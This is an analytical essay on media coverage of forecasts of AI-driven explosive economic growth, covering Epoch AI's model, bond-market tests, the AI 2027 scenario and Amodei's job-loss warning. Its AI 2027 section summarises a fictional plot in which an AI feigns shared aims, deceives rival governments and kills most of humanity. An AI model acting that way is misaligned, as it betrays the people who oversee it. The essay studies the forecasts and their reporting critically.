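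Davidson told the same history but included warnings that Curr omitted. Estimates for the early centuries are very unreliable. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for well over a century, so the acceleration may have ended long ago. Davidson started from a long-run growth model by his colleague David Roodman, which predicts the explosion around 2043 but also implies that growth should already have been about 7% in 2020. Actual growth was about 3% in the years before the pandemic. Adjusting the model to start from actual growth delayed the explosion by about forty years.

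Curr writes in the second paragraph that the "evangelists of Silicon Valley" maintain that AGI "will soon lift annual GDP growth to 20-30% a year, or more". The range is the same as in Cotra's definition, but Cotra and Davidson had given it a probability and a deadline of 2100, and Davidson had thought such growth unlikely within twenty years. Curr gives no probability, and the only deadline is "soon". Curr mentions neither Cotra nor Davidson in the briefing, and names no one who personally predicts growth of 20–30%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes closest to being one of these evangelists, but Curr cites him only for a prediction that AI will start producing "novel insights".

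Growth economists had worked on the theory for years, and the people who turned it into a forecast worked for a grant-maker and a research group. The word "evangelists" obscures this origin. It encourages the wariness that a sales pitch deserves, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the idea came from chief executives raising money.

Most of the people Curr cites are in fact academics. The briefing names 18 people:

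- Eleven are present-day academics, nearly all economists: Daron Acemoglu, Philip Trammell, Anton Korinek, William Nordhaus, Greg Clark, Tyler Cowen, Philippe Aghion, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi.
- Four are economists of the past: Thomas Malthus, Frank Ramsey, William Baumol and Robert Lucas.
- Two work for technology companies, Altman at OpenAI and Dominic Coey at Meta.
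- One, Anson Ho, works for Epoch AI.

Seven of the nine pieces of research that Curr relies on come from academics, including Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect and Clark's figures on medieval wages. The other two come from Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario.

The sourcing is unusually strong for a magazine article, though the academics are closer to the forecasting groups than their job titles suggest. Trammell and Korinek reviewed drafts of Davidson's report in depth. Chow and Halperin thank Clancy, Besiroglu, Trammell and Cowen in their own paper. Such ties are normal in a field this small, but they mean that the eleven academics' opinions are not all independent. The list also includes no trade unionist, regulator or manager, although much of the briefing concerns what would happen to workers.

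The first doubter, Acemoglu, appears as early as the fifth paragraph, but Curr immediately points out that his estimate covers few tasks and rests partly on evidence from 2023. The case for an explosion then takes up several paragraphs, drawing on Ho, the AI Futures Project, Altman and Nordhaus. Cowen and Aghion's case for bottlenecks comes about halfway through. After a discussion of wages, Coey replies that AI could change life enormously even if measured growth stayed modest. The evidence that investors don't expect an explosion appears only in the second-to-last paragraph, and the article ends with a warning that everyone may be "in for a big surprise".

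The article opens and closes with the believers' view, but the three people it seems to have interviewed all urge caution. Ho says that Epoch's model is "definitely wrong", Cowen lists things that could slow growth, and Halperin says that markets don't put a high probability on an explosion.

Curr made one mistake about the economics. Citing Trammell and Korinek, he wrote that even fully automated production would not bring a growth explosion if technology did not improve, because growth would settle at a constant rate. But a constant rate can exceed 30%, as Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation showed. Curr seems to have used "truly explosive" to mean growth that keeps accelerating, which is closer to a singularity.

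### Epoch AI's model and the $25 trillion

The largest numbers in the briefing come from a model that Epoch AI published in March 2025. *GATE* (2025) describes it as three linked parts. In the first, investment in chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better software. The second converts effective compute into the share of human tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. In the third, people, digital workers and other capital produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

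Curr reports that growth in the model passes 20% a year once AI can automate about a third of tasks. This is accurate, including the word "can". But 20% is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. According to Potlogea and Ho, passing 30% requires automating 50–70% of tasks.

The 20% also depends on the model's default settings, which leave out several things that would slow growth. Epoch offers three optional corrections: companies invest too little in research because others share the benefits, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. That is less than half of 30%, though it is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak and would be astonishing for the whole world. Growth in the model still becomes explosive around full automation.

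Curr mentions OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project and says that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was 50 times as much, or $25 trillion. In the model, "optimal" means best for an imaginary planner who runs the world economy and wants people to consume as much as possible over the long run. On the default settings, the planner also knows in advance how much automation each dollar will buy. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If the planner can be sure that AI will soon do most of their work, it makes sense to spend a quarter of world output to automate it sooner.

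Real investors lack that certainty. When Potlogea and Ho added uncertainty and shared research benefits, the planner's spending fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above what companies were spending. They said they could not fully explain the gap. They allowed that the world might be investing too little, or that their model might be wrong in ways investors could see. Curr didn't mention the second explanation. A figure fifty times the size of the industry's biggest project is at least as much a reason to doubt the model as to invest more.

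Curr reported that economists thought the model was too optimistic about the incentives to invest in research, while people at AI companies told Ho that it underestimated how fast AI could improve itself.

Marketing AI Institute, which writes about AI for marketers, later reported that "according to The Economist" AI might need an estimated $25 trillion that year. It did not mention the planner, Epoch or the model, so the estimate appeared to come from The Economist, which had no model of its own.

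### What interest rates say about an explosion

Near the end, Curr turned to a test of whether investors believe such forecasts. It began as *AGI and the EMH*, an essay that three young economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), posted on an online forum for effective altruists in January 2023. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, shared it in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). By November the three had turned it into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, which took its 30% threshold from Davidson.

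The reasoning starts with saving. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and many would rather borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates have to rise. Frank Ramsey worked out the relationship early in the twentieth century, and in its simplest form it is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth.

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer having something now rather than later, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly they want an even standard of living over time. Suppose impatience is 1% and γ is 1. The real interest rate is then 3% with 2% growth and 31% with 30% growth. If γ is 2, the rate with 30% growth is 61%.

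Long-term interest rates should therefore start rising well before the growth explosion, as soon as investors expect it. Chow and colleagues also argued, though Curr left this out, that fear of extinction should raise rates, because people don't save for a future they don't expect to see.

Share prices are a worse guide, because an explosion would raise companies' future profits but also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Share prices would fall if γ is above 1, because rates would rise faster than profits, and would rise if γ is below 1. Curr reports that macroeconomists tend to expect a fall and finance professors a rise. High valuations for technology companies are therefore weak evidence that investors expect an explosion.

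To test the rule in practice, Chow and colleagues looked at inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. The data go back only a few decades, so these periods overlap heavily, and they called the pattern only suggestive. They found similar results using survey forecasts of inflation from 89 countries.

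When the essay was written, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. According to the essay, this meant that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Curr took both possibilities seriously, saying first that investors weren't convinced and then that they might be in for a surprise.

The test can count against a high probability of explosive growth soon, but it is much weaker evidence against the original forecast. Davidson gave a minimum chance of 10% spread over eight decades, which is quite compatible with low interest rates on 30-year bonds.

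Curr also cited Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), which had come out as a draft nine days before the briefing. It found that bond yields fell on average around the release of new AI models. If new models had made investors expect explosive growth, yields should have risen. But fear of extinction also raises yields, so the fall could mean that investors expected less growth or that they feared extinction less, and bond prices alone can't show which.

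Economists have since questioned the test itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar is worth less to people when they are rich. If it means new goods, such as cures for diseases that are now fatal, people may want to save for them.

Relying on averages is another problem, because someone who expects AI to take their wages may save more even if the economy as a whole is about to boom. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built models in which people's prospects differ, and reached opposite conclusions about interest rates a year apart. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates, because households would compete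 to build up wealth before it arrived. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a newer Maresca model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In that model, investors demand returns on shares over 20 percentage points above the safe rate, compared with 6 before.

Growth of 11% is well short of explosive, so the newer result doesn't directly contradict Chow and colleagues' case, but it weakens the inference Curr drew from their case. If big changes in growth can leave bond yields flat or push them down, calm bond markets don't show that investors have considered and rejected the possibility of an AI boom.

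Readers took different points from the briefing. A research programme at the London School of Economics, where Aghion works, reposted only Aghion's remark that AI might help the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. The political blog Outside the Beltway titled its post "A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish".

### Tim Harford's 20%

The economist and columnist Tim Harford took up the subject in the *Financial Times* on 4 September 2025. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) began by asking how fast AI could make the economy grow, and advised: "If you want press coverage, make it a big one." He reposted the column on his website in October, and Singapore's *The Straits Times* ran it the same month.

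Harford reported that ARK Invest, an investment firm that specialises in disruptive technology, thought growth of 7% a year plausible. Epoch AI had suggested more than 20% "once certain preconditions are met", and Acemoglu expected an extra 0.1 percentage points. Harford didn't explain that Epoch's condition was AI able to do about a third of all tasks. He also left out the 30% figure, Davidson and every stated probability.

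He then calculated that at 20% growth, the economy would double three times a decade and children would grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents. Over the thirty years that Harford uses for a generation, they would actually become about 237 times richer (1.2 to the 30th power). He seems to have rounded the doubling time, as Vox may have done, since nine doublings multiply income by 512. Curr made a similar error, writing that output growing at 0.1% a year takes "nearly a millennium" to double, when it takes about 693 years. All three errors make the change look more dramatic than it would be. Compound growth is hard to judge without calculating it, and editors are unlikely to question a number that already sounds absurd.

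Harford argued mainly from history. In the late 1960s, population growth was near its peak, more people were going to school and university than ever, and engineers were using computers to design better computers. An economist might sensibly have predicted that economic growth was about to double. Instead it slumped in the United States after 1970, and Harford thinks it has been disappointing since.

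The example is a good warning against assuming that more brainpower automatically means more growth. It is weaker against the claim about AI, which concerns machines that replace researchers and workers outright, because computers in the 1960s helped people who were still essential. Clancy had made much the same historical argument in *Asterisk* two years earlier, and Besiroglu had answered it, but Harford gave his readers only the skeptical side.

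Harford also used two ideas from an essay by the economist Luis Garicano. One is Baumol's cost disease. When some things become much cheaper to produce, people spend a growing share of their money on things that haven't, such as restaurant meals and healthcare, so further progress in making the cheap things barely affects total growth. The other is the O-ring effect, another name for the problem of weak links. It is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. One of Harford's examples is an AI that writes well for weeks and then makes a mistake that ends its user's career.

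Neither idea permanently rules out explosive growth. *AI and Economic Future*, a set of slides by Charles Jones, sums up simulations built on weak links with the line "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

Michael Kremer introduced the O-ring theory in a 1993 paper, as Conversable Economist notes. In another paper that year, he compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their initial populations, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. Davidson cites that paper as evidence for the feedback between ideas and population. In his forecast of explosive growth, AI takes the place of people in that feedback.

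## AI 2027: from a written scenario to the vice president's reading

In April 2025, three months before *The Economist*'s briefing, one of the groups behind the research in it published its own account of the boom as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs from 2025 to about 2030. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from its first clumsy AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to machines that run almost everything. Earlier forecasts of explosive growth had mostly reached the public as a percentage, whereas *AI 2027* included spies, a whistleblower and two endings. Within seven weeks of its publication, the vice president of the United States said he had read it.

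### A year of research every week

OpenBrain trains its AI above all to do AI research, so each model helps build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that in one week the company improves its algorithms as much as its human staff alone would in a week and a half. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Four milestones then follow in the faster of the two versions of *AI 2027*:

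- March 2027: a superhuman coder, which can do the best human programmer's work in AI research, but faster and more cheaply.
- August 2027: a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the same for all the intellectual work in AI research.
- November 2027: a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at AI research than any human.
- December 2027: artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every intellectual task.

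In March the AI coders match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times as fast. The multiplier on algorithmic progress still rises only to 4, because experiments take time to run and the AI isn't yet good at choosing them. As its judgement improves, the multiplier climbs to 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September, when OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace. Overall AI progress in June is therefore about (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times its normal speed.

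The story therefore includes bottlenecks, but the writer Steve Newman thought they were too loose. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post the AI Futures Project published a few weeks after the launch, summarises his objection: *AI 2027* estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, but had AI do it in about one. If even 2% of that century's work still went at human speed, that part alone would take two years.

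Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply that the authors endorsed, said that once an AI is better than every human researcher, no thinking has to be done at human speed. He considered computing power for experiments the more serious limit, but argued that much better researchers could learn far more from the same amount. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, that essentially nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI improves at that kind of research judgement.

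### A robot economy that triples in a year

The explosive growth comes in the later chapters. By autumn 2027 China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models, an arms race is under way, and researchers find signs that the newest AI is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, it decides not to, and in 2028 OpenBrain releases a superintelligence to the public. The United States and China set up special economic zones without red tape, where AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to direct workers building robot factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

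On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues support that figure with what they call "napkin math" about a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, while the plant probably weighs well under a million tons. So a factory can already produce its own weight in less than a year. But Tesla's plant assembles steel, chips and batteries that come from other factories and from mines, and a robot economy would have to multiply those factories and mines as well.

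The same appendix cites the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, then describes growth far above the 30% a year in both. In the story, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 32, within a few years. An economy that had doubled every 20 years would then double every seven or eight months and triple in a year.

By late 2029 people are obsolete, and they either collect a luxurious basic income or pretend to do their old jobs. In 2030 the AI, which has only pretended to share human aims, kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee switches to a safer kind of AI and people stay in control, though a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power.

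### The most likely year and the middle year

*AI 2027* states at the top of its website that the scenario "represents our best guess", and a little further down that it depicts "one of many possible futures". Co-author Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, was more guarded in his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four out of five possible futures would move more slowly.

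These descriptions can be reconciled, because a forecast has more than one kind of middle. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year for AI to reach human level. Their medians, the years by which they gave it an even chance, were later. Invented numbers show how far apart the two can be:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens in that year | 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 41% |
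| Chance that it has happened by then | 20% | 35% | 45% | 53% | 59% | – |

Someone with these beliefs, whose median is 2030, can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 80% chance it won't happen then.

Most surprises cause delays, which pushes the median later. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. Each probably won't happen, so a story made of likely events leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

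Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median forecast of 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by publication. The rest of the team had medians between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander explained that they kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". The website's introduction did not explain the difference between mode and median until November 2025, when a note was added "to prevent misunderstandings".

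### Writing it to be read

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he worried that the company was acting recklessly. AI 2027's main credential was a similar scenario he had written in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly anticipated several developments, including American limits on chip exports.

*The New York Times* reported that the team spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions, then brought in Alexander to help turn them into a narrative. On AXRP, Lifland described a less orderly process. He wrote a first draft of the story in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team forecast computing power early and put the results straight into the text, but only later worked on its forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve after that. By then, moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland said the later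 forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The research pages attached to the scenario are thus more like a defence of 2027, a year the team already had in mind, than a calculation that produced it.

They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last. His co-authors wrote, "The fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland thought the rewriting probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

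The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks and 166,000 viewers of Kokotajlo and Alexander's launch interview. The first figure doesn't show how many people read the scenario, since a visit can last a few seconds. The Dwarkesh Podcast titled the interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, without a "could" or "might", though the host said he came in skeptical. Kokotajlo also appeared on *Hard Fork*, the *Times*'s technology podcast, and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

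### Kevin Roose's column

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, visited Kokotajlo and Lifland the week before publication, and his column appeared in the week of the launch. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted it as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*. The column begins with "The year is 2027" and describes Chinese spies, a White House rushing to retaliate and engineers whose models have begun to deceive them. Roose doesn't explain that a nonprofit imagined all this until the second paragraph. The opening, which borrows the scenario's own technique, is gripping, but readers picture the events before they learn how likely anyone thinks they are.

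Roose was frank about his sources, reporting that Kokotajlo had once put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He called some of the group's views extreme and mentioned both men's ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has warned about AI for years. He also showed the report in advance to a critic, Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle. Farhadi told him that the forecast didn't "seem to be grounded in scientific evidence", but his quoted remarks don't identify a flawed step in it, so readers could only compare how confident the experts were.

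Roose's own doubts were more useful. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he wasn't convinced that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills it needed, and he distrusted forecasts of exponential progress without bottlenecks. Newman developed much the same objection in detail a few weeks later.

The main qualification that went missing was about the date. Kokotajlo left it out himself when he told Roose that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Roose then wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years. That matched the quote, but it didn't match Kokotajlo's median of 2028 very well, and it was plainly too early for some of his co-authors.

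Roose also wrote that the scenario ends in late 2027, but only the shared part of the story ends then. Both endings continue for years, and the robot economy appears in them. When Roose asked what life would be like in 2030 and whether any of us would have jobs, Kokotajlo described robot factories producing everything people need, or possibly a polluted sky and no people. The column contains no other economics, and Roose quoted no economist.

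### Ross Douthat asks where the money comes from

Six weeks later Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the same newspaper, interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast. The presentation was more apocalyptic than Roose's. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) opened with Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and the possibility of "some kind of machine god" by 2027. A headline on the transcript used the phrase "Total A.I. Domination".

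Douthat's questions were much more practical. He asked how a society gets richer when people lose their jobs. Kokotajlo answered that AI would do each job better and more cheaply, so businesses would lower their prices, new technology would arrive faster and GDP would go "to the moon". Douthat pointed out that earlier waves of automation had freed people for new jobs. Kokotajlo thought that this time AI could do the new jobs too, and that companies and governments would buy off the protesters with handouts.

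Douthat didn't ask how fast GDP would grow, and "to the moon" could mean 5% or 200%. Cheaper work alone gives the kind of one-off gain that Acemoglu calculated, but explosive growth also requires machines to build more machines.

Douthat doubted that superintelligence could quickly replace plumbers, because even a perfect robot design would still require land, supply chains and planning permission. He guessed that going from the design to large numbers of factories would take five to ten years. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster, because governments would waive the rules. He thought that a president who was worried about China, and who heard that AI could transform the economy in one year without regulations or ten years with them, would probably choose the faster option.

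This is the bottleneck argument from the growth literature, made by someone who knows it from writing about zoning. Kokotajlo's reply depends on a prediction about politics, which may be right, since governments at war have converted whole industries quickly. But expertise in AI does little to support that prediction. An economist or a planning official could have challenged him on it, but the format allowed only one guest.

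Kokotajlo reminded Douthat that the future was hard to predict and that this was one particular scenario. He said he was now guessing "more like 2028", and Douthat joked about the extra year of civilisation. Listeners probably thought Kokotajlo had changed his mind since April, but his median had already been 2028 when the scenario came out.

### JD Vance reads "the paper"

Within days, Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome, where both were attending Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, as Catholic News Agency (2025) reported on 21 May. When AI came up, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

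Douthat asked whether the American government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

People who wanted the scenario to build support for slowing down have disagreed about Vance's answer ever since. Some thought it showed that the message had failed, because he went straight to the rivalry with China. Others were encouraged that a vice president treated a pause as an open question, after a decade in which Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China. The second view seems fairer to what Vance said. But a politician saying he has read something is weak evidence that it changed his mind, and Vance could have worried about China without reading the scenario.

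Vance's reading became part of the scenario's reputation. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which calls for a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced the group by saying that Vance had read its first essay, which it described as a report "predicting dire outcomes". It did not mention that essay's slowdown ending or the odds.

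### Whether a story can be a forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a story partly because people can check whether it turns out to be wrong. For example, they predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks, close to the 70% that a typical skilled user scores. They also predicted how many Americans would call AI the country's biggest problem in a Gallup poll. They invited bets too, and Diego Basch wagered $100 that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028.

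Writing out the details was useful to the authors too. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while to write a happy ending in which the world slows down for longer than a few months, but couldn't come up with politics that seemed realistic. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, recommended the scenario, saying that such writing "can help notice important questions".

However, every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that an AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story. He also thought it less than 50% likely that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, although that happens in the more likely of the two endings. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more believable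 than a vague one.

Leaving out unlikely events doesn't solve the problem, because many of them become likely over time. An event with a 3% chance each month has about a two-in-three chance of happening within three years, but an author who always writes down the most likely next event will never include it. Lifland thought that, if anything, the scenario had too few wild events. Roose feared the opposite, that the need for drama would leave no room for boring futures in which AI mostly behaves well.

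The authors added the slowdown ending partly so that readers wouldn't think them more certain than they were. But the title names a single year, and Lifland later blamed it for some of the attention to exactly 2027. The Citrini memo of February 2026, also written as a story from the future, had a similar problem. Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the project had offered prizes for them. More alternatives would have made it much harder to mistake AI 2027 for the expected future.

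The story format shaped the scenario's message about China more than any other part. Chapters have titles such as "China Wakes Up" and "China Steals Agent-2", and the plot moves forward each time a rival draws closer. In the race ending, the competition ruins both countries because each trusts an AI that is deceiving it. A reader who stops after the theft would miss this warning against racing and could reasonably conclude that the danger is losing. *AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation", and Kokotajlo repeated this to Douthat, but a spy plot is easier to remember than a disclaimer. *AI 2040*, by the same team, does make a recommendation, and its main subject is the deal with China.

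### A sloth with an abacus

The sharpest criticism of the dates came from readers who checked the mathematics. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had measured the coding tasks AI could complete by how long they would take a skilled person. This "time horizon" had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. One version of the AI 2027 forecast assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last.

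Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

In this calculation, AI's time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts with one-hour tasks or one-second tasks. The mathematics is the same as that of the singularity in growth models. Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit, complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years on the authors' assumptions.

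The AI Futures Project admitted that its work on this part was "quick-and-dirty", but argued that the recent speed-up was real and that it had relied more on another method. In July 2025 it pushed back its median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. Lifland later credited Johnson and a blogger called titotal with finding real problems, though he thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of work. The specific flaw came to light in comment sections rather than in *The New York Times*, which had published Farhadi's general dismissal.

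### How newspapers reported the new dates

At the end of 2025 the team released a new forecasting model with later dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now 2030, two years later than when AI 2027 was published, and his most likely year had moved from 2027 to about 2028 or 2029. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *The Independent* instead warned that AI "could be last technology humanity ever builds".

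In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post, the AI Futures Project complained that both papers, along with *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*, had compared its old most likely year with the medians in its new model. They had also treated Lifland's numbers, including his median of 2035 for AGI, as Kokotajlo's, because the project's website displayed Lifland's by default.

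The two mistakes can make a small change look large. Kokotajlo's median moved by two years. Comparing his old most likely year, 2027, with his new median of 2030 makes the change look like three years, and comparing it with Lifland's 2035 makes it look like eight.

The website had labelled the numbers as Lifland's, so reporters could have avoided misattributing them. The other mistake was partly the project's fault. The project conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and few journalists would have looked for a different starting date when the website had been called AI 2027 for nine months.

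The dates moved again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is a somewhat less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which followed *AI 2040*, moved the team's dates slightly earlier still.

### The story and the world at the end of 2026

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive in early 2028, and the superintelligence it places in December 2027 would arrive in the spring of 2029. This is still much closer to the scenario than to the usual forecasts made in 2025.

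An outside reader's *AI 2027 Tracker* reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It followed 53 predictions and counted 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or impossible to test. Excluding those raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. A reporter could accurately cite either percentage, but both somewhat overstate the scenario's reliability, because its early chapters mostly extend existing trends and its authors had said that their uncertainty grew sharply after 2026.

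In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders noted that AI company revenue was ahead of the scenario, while AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at $100 billion a year by July, so at least one of them was earning at a rate of $50 billion or more.

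AI's coding ability, which drives the plot, is improving quickly but still trails the scenario. *AI 2027* said that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with an 80% success rate. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, and that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it will be around 60 hours in March 2027 and will reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028. The companies' unreleased models may be further along, and in the story an unreleased model reaches the milestone first.

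## The Anthropic chief's warning about entry-level office jobs

On 28 May 2025, a week after Vance's comments on *AI 2027* were reported, the news site Axios published an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The article, *Behind the Curtain*, opened with his view that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was then just above 4%.

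The earlier forecasts were published in a paper or on a website, where a skeptical reader could look up the method. Amodei cited no research for his 50% figure, as CNN (2025) pointed out in a newsletter two days later, so anyone who wanted to check it had to start from what his two interviewers, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, chose to report.

### What Amodei said and what Axios wrote

The article, headlined "A white-collar bloodbath", uses "bloodbath" twice more, but never in a quotation from Amodei. "Job apocalypse" is also the reporters' phrase. Amodei used milder language, saying that most people were "unaware that this is about to happen", that AI companies had a duty to be honest about it, and that the industry should stop "sugar-coating" it.

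The two famous figures are paraphrases too. Readers can't tell whether Amodei gave a probability, or whether the one-to-five-year timeframe applied to the job losses as well as the unemployment. He repeated the claim many times afterwards, so the paraphrase is probably close. But the only unemployment figure quoted in his own words comes from a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget balances and "20% of people don't have jobs". The reporters called this "one very possible scenario", though the article's opening lines present 20% as the top of a forecast.

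The two parts of the forecast are also hard to reconcile. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so raising unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and raising it to 20% would put about 27 million more out of work. For those 27 million to be half of all entry-level white-collar workers, there would have to be 54 million such workers, about a third of everyone with a job. Axios didn't define "entry-level" or "white-collar". Under a broad definition, 10% unemployment is conceivable, but 20% would require many other people to lose their jobs as well.

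The labour economist Aaron Sojourner told CNN's columnist that the scenario would take a 30% jump in labour productivity, which he called "wildly unprecedented". A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If unemployment goes from 4% to 20%, the number of people working falls by a sixth, so for output to rise by 10% in the same year, each remaining worker has to produce 1.10 / 0.83 = 1.32 times as much. If the rise in unemployment were spread over five years, with 10% growth each year, productivity would have to rise by about 14% a year, compared with 2–3% when offices adopted computers in the 1980s and 1990s. The scenario is internally consistent, but it needs AI that replaces people outright, as in the growth models, and even then the economy would grow at only a third of the explosive rate.

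### Eight thousand layoffs

Axios quoted four people besides Amodei, none of them an economist. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, told the reporters that AI would "eviscerate" entry-level office work for people under 30. The other three quotations were already public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had told a podcast in January that AI would soon do the work of a mid-level engineer, and Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, had written in *The New York Times* that AI was breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder. Under the label "The other side", the reporters quoted Sam Altman, the head of rival AI company OpenAI, who had written eight months earlier that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Altman's remark is about the very long run and doesn't dispute anything Amodei said.

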